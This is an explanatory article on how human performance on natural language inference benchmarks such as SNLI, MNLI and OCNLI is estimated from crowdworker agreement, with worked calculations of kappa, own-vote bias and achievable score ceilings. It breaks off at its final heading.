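# Estimating Human Performance on Natural Language Inference Benchmarks from Annotator Agreement

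## How inference benchmarks get their gold labels

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a program reads a sentence called the premise, assumes it is true, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, must be false, or could be either. Researchers also call the task recognizing textual entailment, after a series of challenges that began in 2005. It became a popular test for machines because, as Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) explain in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, a system must thoroughly understand both sentences but doesn't have to solve any other hard problem.

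The two best-known English inference benchmarks are the Stanford corpus (SNLI) and its successor, the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). The gold labels in both come from votes by paid online workers. This makes human performance hard to estimate, because a person's score measures their agreement with a small group of people, which sometimes includes that person.

### The task and its three labels

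Each premise-hypothesis pair gets one of three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave SNLI's workers instructions with an example of each label, all using the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." If the premise is true, this is true too.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise leaves both open.
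- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." Dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The order of the sentences matters. Two dogs in a field entail animals outdoors, while animals outdoors do not entail two dogs.

Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, trace the working definition of entailment to the 2005 challenge, whose organizers said that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical person would infer the hypothesis from the text. This is looser than strict logic because typical people use a lot of background knowledge. When Samuel Bowman, SNLI's lead author, tagged 100 of its test pairs by hand, 47 needed commonsense knowledge about the world. In *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, Bowman (2016) gives the example of a girl making a snow angel. She is playing in snow, but only a reader who knows how people make snow angels can infer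 that.

Some pairs have no settled answer even for careful readers. Suppose the premise says that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the hypothesis says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. A reader who assumes that both sentences describe the same sinking will call this a contradiction, and one who doesn't will call it neutral. Bowman and colleagues point out that neither assumption works as a general rule. If all sentences describe one event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". If different sentences never describe the same event, almost nothing is a contradiction except between broad universal claims. To address this in SNLI, they made both sentences captions for a single imagined photo, so that a worker could safely assume "the dog" in one was the dog in the other. They say this greatly reduces the problem but doesn't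 remove it.

### Writing the pairs

SNLI's creators hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other crowdworkers had written for about 30,000 pictures. Each new caption became a hypothesis, and the label the worker had been asked to write for became its author's label. Because every worker had to write all three kinds of caption, the three labels are almost equally common.

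The project produced 570,152 pairs. Workers could consult a growing page of frequently asked questions, but they received no annotation manual or training in linguistics. Bowman counts this as a strength because the labels then reflect what ordinary readers take a sentence to mean. However, two ordinary readers may draw the line between "definitely" and "might be" in different places, and the corpus has no rule for deciding which of them is right.

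MNLI uses the same method as SNLI with harder text. Williams and colleagues drew premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. The average premise is 22 words long, against 14 in SNLI. For each premise, one of 387 workers on Hybrid, a similar platform, wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The wording of the prompt varied slightly by genre. This gave about 433,000 pairs. Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test sets (the held-out pairs on which researchers tune and score their systems), so models are also tested on styles that were not in their training data.

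### Five votes for one label

Most training pairs have only the author's label, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree with it. A test set needs more than one unchecked label, so both teams added a validation round. They showed finished pairs to four more workers, each of whom chose one label per pair. These validation labels and the author's label make five votes per pair.

The SNLI team validated all 20,000 development and test pairs and about 37,000 training pairs, for a total of 56,951, or about a tenth of the corpus. After removing some random guesses from an early batch, they limited the work to about 30 trusted workers. The MNLI team validated all 40,000 development and test pairs.

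The gold label is the label that at least three of the five votes share, and it counts as the correct answer in the benchmark. With three labels to choose from, five votes can split in only five ways: 5–0–0, 4–1–0, 3–2–0, 3–1–1 and 2–2–1. Only the last leaves a pair without a gold label. This happened to about 2% of the validated pairs in each corpus, and both teams tell researchers to leave those pairs out of scoring. That reduces SNLI's development and test sets from 10,000 pairs each to 9,842 and 9,824, according to *StructBERT* (2019), a language-model paper. The two halves of MNLI's development set, also 10,000 pairs each, shrink to 9,815 and 9,832, according to Hugging Face's *multi_nli* dataset page. The five voters disagreed most on the excluded pairs, so human and machine accuracy on these benchmarks is measured on a slightly easier set than the one the workers wrote.

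Two pairs from SNLI's development set show how much the rule can hide. The first letter in each row of votes is the author's.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Votes | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | E E E E E | entailment |
| A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | N N E C N | neutral |

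The males in the soccer pair could be boys, so even that entailment isn't strict, but every annotator accepted it. The umbrella pair divided them. Neutral is easy to defend, because the costume could be anything. The worker who chose entailment perhaps took the second caption as a fuller description of the same photo. The contradiction vote is harder to explain and may be a slip. The three neutral votes were just enough for a gold label. If one of those three people had chosen entailment instead, the count would have been 2–2–1 and the pair would have dropped out of the benchmark. In the scoring, it still counts as much as the soccer pair, and an answer of "entailment" is marked wrong.

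### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which someone's answer matches the gold label. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two people who labelled the same pair chose the same label, so it can be calculated without gold labels.

The SNLI paper prints five randomly chosen development pairs with all their votes, including the two in the table. Two of the others are unanimous contradictions, and on the third the votes split four to one for neutral over entailment. Five voters form ten couples. All ten couples agree on each of the three unanimous pairs, which gives 1.0. Six agree on the four-to-one pair, which gives 0.6. Only the three couples among the neutral voters agree on the umbrella pair, which gives 0.3. Raw agreement is the average over the five pairs, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.78, or 78%.

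Some of that agreement would have come about if nobody had read the sentences. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from 1971, takes this part out. The 25 votes contain 11 contradictions, 7 neutrals and 7 entailments, or shares of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. Two people who voted blindly in those proportions would agree with probability 0.44² + 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.35. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that could lie beyond chance:

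κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.78 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The older Cohen's kappa also measures agreement beyond chance, but between two fixed annotators. Fleiss' kappa suits crowdsourcing, where different people label different items.

Over the validated SNLI pairs, Bowman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The lower agreement on neutral is unsurprising because it borders on both other labels. A hypothesis can be nearly certain or nearly impossible and still be neutral. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about one third, so a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators gave the same pair the same label about 80% of the time.

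Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label dominates. If there were two labels and one applied to 90% of items, two annotators who guessed at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time, so a raw agreement of 85% would mean little. James (2026) warns about this in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. James also notes that the usual adjectives for kappa values, such as "moderate" and "substantial", rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts, so it is safer not to attach one to a kappa of 0.70.

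Neither statistic measures whether the labels are correct. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that two annotators can give identical labels and both be mistaken. They distinguish how often annotators match each other, how often an annotator or model matches the combined human label, and how often either matches the true label, which nobody can observe. In NLI, the gold label is used in place of the true label. Among the 25 votes above, pairs of voters agree 78% of the time, but 22 of the votes, or 88%, match the gold label. Both figures are often called "agreement", so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

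### What "human performance" can mean

Once a benchmark has gold labels, a person's answers can be scored against them in the same way as a model's. The term "human score" can refer to at least three different quantities.

One measure of human performance is the accuracy of a single person. Xu and colleagues define their "average" annotator by picking an annotator at random and using that person's label. On the umbrella pair, a random pick from the five voters is right three times out of five. Single-person accuracy is lowered by anything that goes wrong when one person works alone, such as lapses of attention and unusual readings. The often-quoted figure of about 89% for SNLI and MNLI measures this kind of accuracy.

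Human performance can also be measured as the accuracy of a panel. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured people on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that includes MNLI. They hired five new workers for every example and scored the majority vote against the existing gold label, so one person's mistake doesn't affect the score if the others outvote it. This panel baseline is closer to how the gold labels were made.

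The achievable ceiling is the expected score, against the gold labels as they stand, of someone who always gives the label that a very large population of annotators would choose most often. This person would do about as well as knowledge of human judgment allows, but would still lose points because some gold labels are wrong by mistake or by chance. If most of the population would call the umbrella pair an entailment, but the five workers who happened to vote on it leaned towards neutral, the answer "entailment" would be marked wrong. The ceiling is therefore below 100%, and the next sections are largely about how far below.

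Published comparisons mix individual and majority-vote human scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the human scores on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE whose leaderboard ranks people alongside models. The human score of 80% on a word-sense task is an average over individuals, while the 93.6% on a textual entailment task is the accuracy of a majority vote of five people. The leaderboard lists both scores in the same row. Some of the gap between them reflects the tasks, and some may reflect the different ways they were calculated.

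The choice matters because people most often use the number to judge headroom, meaning how much room for improvement a benchmark has left before its scores stop distinguishing good systems from better ones. Williams and colleagues justified building MNLI partly by noting that the best models on SNLI were already within a few percentage points of human accuracy. Nangia and Bowman ran their panels to find out how much headroom GLUE still had. The practice has continued even though these benchmarks no longer test leading systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI, calls for a measured human baseline on every task, from a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who work under the same conditions as the AI system.

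The other use is to support a claim that a model outperforms people. In *DR-BiLSTM* (2018), Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues listed an estimated human performance of 87.7% in their table of SNLI test results. Their own single model scored 88.5%, and they wrote that recent deep learning models surpass human performance on the task. The 87.7% was the average accuracy of the five annotators against the gold labels, so the model beat a typical crowdworker working alone by 0.8 points. A vote among several crowdworkers might well have scored higher than the model.

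## Computing single-annotator agreement and knowing what it counts

Single-annotator agreement is the share of individual labels that equal the gold label. Bowman and colleagues reported it for SNLI in a row headed "Individual label = gold label", and Williams and colleagues did the same for MNLI. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *OCNLI*, reported the same figure for a Chinese corpus of about 56,000 pairs, which they built by adapting the MNLI procedure, with university students as writers and labellers. In one of the corpus's four subsets, "single", the students wrote one hypothesis per label, as in MNLI. In the other three they wrote three per label. For the "encouraged" subset, the team promised a bonus for varied sentences and for contradictions without a negating word. For the "constrained" subset, it limited how many contradictions could contain a negating word.

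| | SNLI | MNLI | OCNLI single | OCNLI multi | OCNLI encouraged | OCNLI constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with five labels | 56,951 | 40,000 | 1,919 | 1,994 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 63.5% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| At least four agree | – | – | 82.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| Single labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
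| Single labels that match the author's label | 85.8% | 85.2% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| Pairs where the vote confirmed the author | 91.2% | 92.6% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| Pairs where the vote overruled the author | 6.8% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Pairs without a gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Agreement varies within each dataset. In SNLI, as the kappa values by label showed, annotators agreed least on neutral pairs. In MNLI, single-annotator agreement ranges from 87.1% for articles from the magazine *Slate* to 90.1% for fundraising letters and for the 9/11 Commission's report.

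### Rebuilding the 89%

The row's name leaves open whether the author's label counts as one of the individual labels and how pairs with no gold label are handled. These choices change the result by a point or two, which is as large as many of the differences between models compared against it. The vote splits can help determine which choices were made.

For SNLI, 58.3% of pairs split 5–0 and 2.0% have no gold label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, picked out the development pairs on which exactly three of the five votes matched, and found 1,514 among SNLI's 10,000, or 15.1%. That leaves 24.6% for the 4–1 splits. Now take 100 pairs and count the labels that equal the gold label:

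- 58.3 pairs × 5 labels = 291.5
- 24.6 pairs × 4 labels = 98.4
- 15.1 pairs × 3 labels = 45.3

The total is 435.2 matches. Dropping the two pairs without a gold label leaves 98 pairs with five labels each, and 435.2 / 490 = 88.8%. Counting those two pairs as misses gives 435.2 / 500 = 87.0%. Counting only the four validation labels on the 98 pairs removes the author's 91.2 matches with gold and gives 344 / 392 = 87.8%. The published 89.0% is closest to the first result. The first calculation, applied to MNLI with Nie and colleagues' 1,599 three-vote pairs out of 10,000, gives 88.6%, against a published 88.7%.

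This reconstruction mixes sources. The 58.3% covers every validated pair, while the 15.1% comes from the development set alone. A three-vote share of 14.2% would give exactly 89.0%. The development set's share may be a little high for the whole corpus, because the 87.7% that Ghaeini and colleagues printed for the test set is also below the overall figure, so annotators may have disagreed more on the held-out pairs than on the validated training pairs. As another check, the splits imply that two annotators agree on 78.0% to 79.5% of pairs, depending on how many of the three-vote pairs split 3–2 and how many 3–1–1. With three equally common labels, that gives a kappa of 0.67 to 0.69, just below the published 0.70.

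The released files give each pair's gold label and individual labels, the author's first, so agreement can be counted exactly. A course notebook by Potts, one of SNLI's creators, shows 785 training pairs marked "-" for no gold label. *StructBERT* lists the number of usable pairs, which implies another 158 without a gold label in the development set and 176 in the test set. Together these make 1,119 of the 56,951 validated pairs, or 2.0%, which matches the published figure. Single-annotator agreement is the number of individual labels that match the gold label divided by five times the number of pairs, using only pairs with a gold label and five nonblank labels. Some validation labels are blank because, according to the readme (Hugging Face hosts a copy), the worker saw the pair but could not annotate it. About nine in ten training pairs have only the author's label, which is also used as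 the gold label and so always matches.

Ghaeini and colleagues' table is an example of the second trap. It lists estimated human performance as 87.7% on the test set and 97.2% on the training set. About 513,000 of the training pairs have only one label, which matches the gold label by definition. Another 36,000 or so have five labels and a gold label. If the roughly 181,000 labels on those pairs match the gold label 89% of the time, the overall rate is (513,000 + 0.89 × 181,000) / 694,000, or 97.1%. The 97.2% is therefore almost certainly an artefact of including pairs that nobody checked.

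### Whose labels are in the average

The 89.0% seems to include the author's label, which is the one the author was instructed to write for, whereas the validators judged the finished pair. On SNLI pairs with a gold label, the author's label matches it 91.2 / 98 = 93.1% of the time. For the average over all five labels to be 89.0%, the validators' labels must match it (5 × 89.0 − 93.1) / 4 = 88.0% of the time. In MNLI, the author's rate is 94.3% and the validators' is 87.3%.

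The validators weren't a random sample of readers either. SNLI's came from a closed group of about 30 trusted workers. Williams and colleagues labelled one percent of MNLI's validation pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus whenever a worker's answer matched theirs, to encourage careful work. OCNLI's labellers were some of the students who had written its hypotheses.

OCNLI also calculates the row differently. Its table gives the share of pairs on which at least four and at least three labels agree, so the row can be recalculated without an outside figure. In the single subset, 62.1% of pairs split 5–0, 20.1% split 4–1 and 16.4% have three matching votes. That gives 440.1 matching labels per 100 pairs, which is 88.0% of all 500 labels and 89.3% of the 493 labels on pairs with a gold label. The published figure is 88.1%, which matches the percentage of all labels within rounding. For the other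 three subsets, the same calculation gives 88.9%, 87.1% and 86.7%, against published values of 88.9%, 87.0% and 86.7%.

So the Chinese and English rows are not strictly comparable. If agreement were calculated as it appears to have been for SNLI, OCNLI's four subsets would score 89.3%, 90.0%, 88.2% and 88.2%. The change is small, but it reverses one comparison. Hu and colleagues say that their labellers agreed more than SNLI's and MNLI's on the single and multi subsets. The 88.1% in their table seems to contradict this for the single subset, but the recalculated 89.3% supports it.

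The row for the author's label has a similar problem, in the other direction. SNLI's 85.8% seems to count the author's label as agreeing with itself, because the four validators alone could not match the author that often. All four match on a unanimous pair, but at most three can on a 4–1 pair, two on a three-vote pair, and one on a pair without a gold label. Their rate therefore cannot be higher than (58.3 × 4 + 24.6 × 3 + 15.1 × 2 + 2.0 × 1) / 400 = 84.8%. Removing the author's match with itself leaves (5 × 85.8 − 100) / 4 = 82.3% for SNLI and, by the same calculation, 81.5% for MNLI. OCNLI's 79.7% to 82.3% only fit if the author's own label was already left out. The gap of three to six points in the table between the English and Chinese corpora is therefore mostly a difference in counting.

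This can mislead later users of the tables. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a harder corpus written to fool existing models, has a table comparing how often its own verifiers and the validators of SNLI and MNLI agreed with the author's label. If the SNLI and MNLI figures are the published ones, they are about three or four points too high for that comparison.

### Taking out each voter's own vote

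A larger problem with the 89% is own-vote bias. Each label helped choose the gold label it is compared with, which raises the match rate.

An extreme case shows how big it can get. Imagine five workers who never read the sentences and pick one of the three labels at random. There are 3⁵ = 243 equally likely ways for them to vote, and in 153 of these, or 63%, some label gets at least three votes and becomes "gold". On those pairs the workers' labels match the gold label 495 times out of 765, which is 65%. A worker guessing at random against an answer key that somebody else had written would match 33% of the time. (By the same arithmetic, the three-vote consensus on about 98% of pairs that Hu and colleagues cite as a sign of high agreement is less impressive than it sounds.)

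The usual remedy is to leave one label out. Compare each label with the majority of the other four, and average over all labels. What happens depends on the split:

| Split | Labels that match the gold label | Labels that match the majority of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4–1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 3–2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5, with 3 ties |
| 3–1–1 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2–2–1 | no gold label | 0 of 5 |

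Among the pairs that have a gold label, leaving out the annotator's own vote changes only the 3–2 row. In one SNLI pair from Nie and colleagues' examples, the premise has a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music", and the original votes were three for entailment and two for neutral. Without one of the entailment votes, the other four are tied at two each, so that voter matched the gold label only because their own vote broke the tie. A neutral voter is wrong in either case, because the other four votes favour entailment by three to one. In the 3–1–1 row, the three majority voters still match, because the other four votes include two for their label and one for each of the others.

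Ties need a rule, and the result depends heavily on it. Tossing a coin between the two tied labels is the neutral choice, and on average it gives each tied voter half a match, so a 3–2 pair contributes 1.5 matches instead of 3. Nobody has published how SNLI's three-vote pairs divide between 3–2 and 3–1–1. If all of them were 3–2, the corrected figure would be

(58.3 × 5 + 24.6 × 4 + 15.1 × 1.5) / 490 = 412.6 / 490 = 84.2%.

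If a fifth of them were 3–1–1, it would be 85.1%. The same calculation gives 83.7% for MNLI. So about 84% is a fair summary for both corpora, around five points below the published row.

Other tie rules give quite different figures for SNLI. Counting ties as misses gives 79.6%, which is too harsh because the voter's label was one of the two leading ones. Dropping the tied labels gives 87.7%, which is too generous because it excludes many of the hardest judgements. Counting ties as matches gives the 88.8% that we started with. Anyone who reports a leave-one-out figure should also state the tie rule.

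The 84.2% figure is still slightly biased upward. Whether a pair has a gold label depends on everyone's vote, so dropping the 2–2–1 pairs removes cases in which each voter would have been counted wrong. For the random voters, leave-one-out gives 53% when those pairs are dropped and exactly 33%, the correct value, when they are kept. For SNLI, keeping them lowers the figure to 82.5%. The 84.2% figure is more comparable to benchmark scores, since models aren't scored on those pairs either.

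Leave-one-out agreement also has an error in the opposite direction, because it compares a label with four votes, while the benchmark's gold labels rest on five. When only two labels are in contention, four votes with ties broken at random are exactly as reliable as three, so the corrected figure measures people against noisier labels than the benchmark uses. A new worker from the same pool, scored against the actual gold labels, would probably get between 84% and 89%. This range is for one person working alone, and the achievable ceiling is higher.

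Xu and colleagues ran into the same bias when estimating an upper limit on how often the average annotator gives the true label. If two annotators are each right with probability *a*, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then they agree at least *a*² of the time. So *a* can be no higher than the square root of their agreement rate. Xu and colleagues average this rate over all 25 pairings of SNLI's five annotators, five of which compare an annotator with themselves and so agree automatically. Including these self-comparisons raises the average agreement on the SNLI test set from about 77% to about 82%, and the limit from 0.879 to 0.904. They went on to use the lower limit, which was usually closer to the truth in their experiments with known answers. The 0.879 is a limit on accuracy against the true label, and its similarity to the 87.7% in Ghaeini and colleagues'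 table is a coincidence.

A cleaner solution is to collect extra labels that aren't used to set the gold label. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) describes a dataset in which workers judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The paper uses one validation label as the gold standard and estimates human performance from additional labels, excluding each worker's labels on sentences they wrote. Among the 68 workers who had given at least 100 such labels, average accuracy was 93.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between workers. After examples with low agreement were pruned, the average rose to 96.1%. The workers were the same, so the three-point gain came from removing disputed examples. Excluding pairs without a gold label from SNLI and MNLI has the same effect on a smaller scale. Those datasets have no extra labels, though,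 because all five went into the vote.

The row's name doesn't show which of these designs a corpus used. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language-understanding tasks, also has an "Individual Label = Gold Label" row. Four annotators labelled each pair, and the row compares each of their labels with the gold label over all pairs. It gives 91.0% for the new Korean inference corpus and 64.5% for KorNLI, an older one translated from English. KorNLI's gold labels differ from the four annotators' majority in 26% of cases, so these annotators clearly didn't choose them. Guessing would therefore match the gold label 33% of the time, well below the annotators' 64.5%. In a table built like SNLI's, 64.5% would be no better than random voting.

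### How agreement became human accuracy

Neither English corpus paper labels the row "human accuracy", but readers came to interpret it that way. When Williams and colleagues placed the best SNLI models "within a few percentage points of human accuracy", they didn't specify which human figure they meant. The only one in their tables is the 89.0%. It appears again in the table of genres, in the column beside the models' accuracies, so readers naturally compare the two.

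The best published scores at the time were already close to 89.0%. Gong, Luo and Zhang (2017), in *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space*, list 88.6% and 88.8% for the two strongest earlier systems, each a combination of several models, and 88.9% for their own. If human accuracy was 89.0%, the gap was a few tenths of a point. "A few percentage points" fits better if Williams and colleagues meant their own test of a leading single model, which scored 86.7%, or if they assumed that people could do better than 89.0%, and their wording allows either reading.

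Within a year, Ghaeini and colleagues listed the number in a results table as "Human Performance (Estimated)", credited it to Gong and colleagues, and placed it among the models, just above their own system. This made it easy to say that machines had overtaken people. In 2019, Storks and colleagues compared human and machine scores across many benchmarks and noticed that the benchmarks where machines were ahead were the ones with relatively low human scores. They also warned that human scores depend on how they are measured. On SWAG, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, one worker scored 82.8% and an ensemble of five scored 88.0%.

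### Why people still use the figure

The agreement figure requires no extra annotation, because a team that wants reliable test labels has to collect several votes anyway, and almost every corpus collected with SNLI's method reports it. The SNLI figure averages about 280,000 judgements, so its sampling error is negligible. A separate human test is usually far smaller. The one Hu and colleagues ran, for example, covered 300 pairs, which gives a score near 90% a standard error of about 1.7 points.

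Single-annotator agreement is also useful for comparing corpora, as long as it is counted the same way in each. Williams and colleagues used it to show that MNLI's labels were about as reliable as SNLI's, even though MNLI's texts were far more varied. The same type of model scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.2% on MNLI, while agreement fell by only 0.3 points, so bad labels are unlikely to have caused the drop. Within MNLI, agreement and model accuracy are barely related. Government reports have nearly the lowest agreement of the ten genres, at 87.4%, yet the model did best on them, at 74.8%.

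The individual votes are also still useful. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a study of how human uncertainty affects automatic evaluation, prints SNLI's human labels next to a language model's answers, including pairs where all the annotators agreed but the model chose a different label. An average can't distinguish these pairs from ones decided by three votes to two, and the difference matters considerably for a model's score against the gold labels.

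## Why the highest possible score exceeds one annotator's agreement

The highest possible score is above the 84% to 89% that a new worker would probably get, because a vote among five people matches majority opinion more closely than one person does. We can calculate the difference with basic probability.

### One voter against five

Imagine that a very large population of annotators labels one pair, and let *p* be the share who choose the most popular label, the population majority label. Suppose for now that only two labels are in contention, and that the five people who vote on the gold label are random, independent draws from this population. The gold label equals the population majority label whenever at least three of the five choose it, which happens with probability

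M(p) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The terms are the probabilities of five, four and three votes for that label. At *p* = 0.8 they are 0.328, 0.410 and 0.205, so *M* = 0.942. Although one person in five disagrees with the majority label, the gold label differs from it only about one time in seventeen.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) uses this standard formula to work out when repeated labels are worth paying for. Three labellers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, but if each is right 90% of the time, going from three labellers to eleven improves the majority's accuracy only a little. The paper treats *p*, a labeller's chance of being right, as the same for every item. For inference pairs it has to vary from item to item, because the soccer pair and the umbrella pair are not equally hard.

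With *p* and *M* in hand, three scores against the gold label follow. The figures in brackets are for *p* = 0.8.

- **A fresh annotator** matches the gold label if both side with the majority or both go against it: pM + (1 − p)(1 − M) (76.5%).
- **A fresh panel of five** produces its own majority vote, which matches the old one with probability M² + (1 − M)² (89.1%).
- **Someone who always gives the population majority label** matches it with probability M (94.2%).

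Subtracting the first formula from the last gives (1 − p)(2M − 1). This is never negative, because *M* is at least one half whenever *p* is. It is zero when everyone agrees, and also when the population splits evenly and there is no majority. It peaks at about 20 points, near *p* = 0.7. So the gap between one person's score and the best possible score comes almost entirely from pairs where a sizeable minority disagrees.

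### A mixture that fits the vote splits

To get a figure for a whole benchmark, we need to know how *p* varies across its pairs. The simplest guess is that there are two kinds of pair. Let 60% of them be easy, with *p* = 0.97, and 40% hard, with *p* = 0.70. Five voters are unanimous on 85.87% of the easy pairs and 17.05% of the hard ones, so the unanimous share overall is

0.6 × 0.8587 + 0.4 × 0.1705 = 58.3%,

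which is what Bowman and colleagues reported for SNLI. The remaining splits also come out close to the observed ones. *M* is 0.9997 for the easy pairs and 0.8369 for the hard ones, so the achievable ceiling is

0.6 × 0.9997 + 0.4 × 0.8369 = 93.5%.

A new annotator scores 97.0% on the easy pairs and 63.5% on the hard ones, or 83.6% overall. The table gives the other results and the results for a second mixture, in which 72% of pairs have *p* = 0.95 and 28% have *p* = 0.60.

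| | SNLI | MNLI | 60/40 mixture | 72/28 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 5–0 | 58.3% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Split 4–1 | 24.6% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 24.1% |
| Any closer split | 17.1% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| Single-annotator agreement | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Fresh annotator | – | – | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| Fresh panel of five | – | – | 89.1% | 87.7% |
| Achievable ceiling | – | – | 93.5% | 91.0% |

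The closer splits in the SNLI and MNLI columns include the roughly 2% of pairs without a gold label. Such pairs cannot occur when there are only two labels. As before, the shares of 4–1 and closer splits are based on Nie and colleagues' counts from the development sets.

Single-annotator agreement is about four points higher than a fresh annotator's score in both mixtures. This own-vote bias is roughly the size estimated by leaving out each voter's own label. Agreement is still below the ceiling, by 5.5 points in the 60/40 mixture and 2.9 in the 72/28 mixture. It therefore overestimates a single annotator's performance and underestimates the highest possible score.

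The fresh panel scores within about a point of single-annotator agreement, but this is a coincidence. The panel gains from voting and loses about as much from having no part in the gold label. Chance also sometimes sways a panel's vote, so even a perfectly run panel, such as the one Nangia and Bowman tried to assemble for MNLI, should fall short of the highest possible score.

### Why five votes don't fix the ceiling

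The 72/28 mixture fits the observed splits at least as well as the 60/40 one, and for MNLI it fits almost exactly. Its ceiling is 2.5 points lower, though, because its hard pairs divide people more evenly, and knowing the population majority helps less in predicting the gold label on such pairs. When a pair divides people 60 to 40, the five-vote gold label goes against the population majority 32% of the time.

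More pairs of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Write *d* = 2*p* − 1 for the majority label's lead over the other one. In the two-label model, the shares of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits depend only on the averages of *d*² and *d*⁴ over all pairs. The ceiling is an average of

M = ½ + (15d − 10d³ + 3d⁵) / 16,

which contains only odd powers. Populations with the same averages of *d*² and *d*⁴ can therefore look identical in the vote splits and still have different ceilings.

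SNLI's splits fit a population in which everyone agrees on 41% of pairs and *p* is 0.78 on the rest, which gives a ceiling of about 96%. They fit just as well if *p* is 0.94 on 76% of pairs and people divide exactly in half on the other 24%, which gives a ceiling of about 88%. Every two-label population with those splits has a ceiling in this range. The low end is hard to believe, since it requires people to be evenly divided on about a quarter of the corpus. But it means the splits alone are not enough to show that the ceiling is above the published 89%. A fresh annotator's score varies much less, from 83.6% to 84.7% across the same range, and the ceiling is always higher than that.

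*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves more generally that, with at least *t* yes-or-no votes per item, a researcher can estimate the first *t* moments of the distribution of *p* (the average of *p*, the average of *p*², and so on) and recover the distribution itself to within an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. More votes per pair therefore help. For instance, the 60/40 and 72/28 mixtures imply different rates at which the gold label contradicts the population majority (6.5% and 9.0% of pairs), and relabelling the same pairs many times can test this directly.

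Emotion labelling has the same problem, with fewer votes per text. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the error rate a perfect classifier would have on GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each, when emotions are grouped into seven classes. One standard estimator gave 25.8% and another gave 39.1%. An actual classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so depending on the estimator, it either has a lot of room to improve or has already reached the limit. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

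### What the two-label model leaves out

Inference has three labels, so a calculation that ignores the third underestimates the ceiling. *M* is still the probability that the population majority label gets at least three votes. When it doesn't, the other votes may be split so that no label gets three, and the pair is dropped from the benchmark. This removes an error for someone who always gives the population majority label. About 2% of pairs are dropped, so if the values of *p* stay the same, the ceilings rise to roughly 93.5 / 0.98 = 95.4% and 91.0 / 0.98 = 92.9%.

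The model also treats annotators as interchangeable, but the hypothesis's author casts one of the five votes, which pulls the gold label towards the author's. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, someone who always gave the population majority label would match the gold label 68.3% of the time, while someone who always gave the author's intended label would match it 70.2% of the time. The ceiling therefore applies to a person who knows what people in general think. A system that picks up traces of the author's instructions in the wording could in principle exceed it.

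Annotators also differ in skill, so a majority vote isn't always more accurate than the best annotator in it. Sheng and colleagues show that if three labellers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right about 91% of the time, which is worse than the best of them alone. If the rates are 75%, 80% and 85%, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which is better than any of the three. The 83.6% for a fresh annotator should therefore be read as an average over a pool, and some people in the pool will do a good deal better.

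### When agreement is the ceiling

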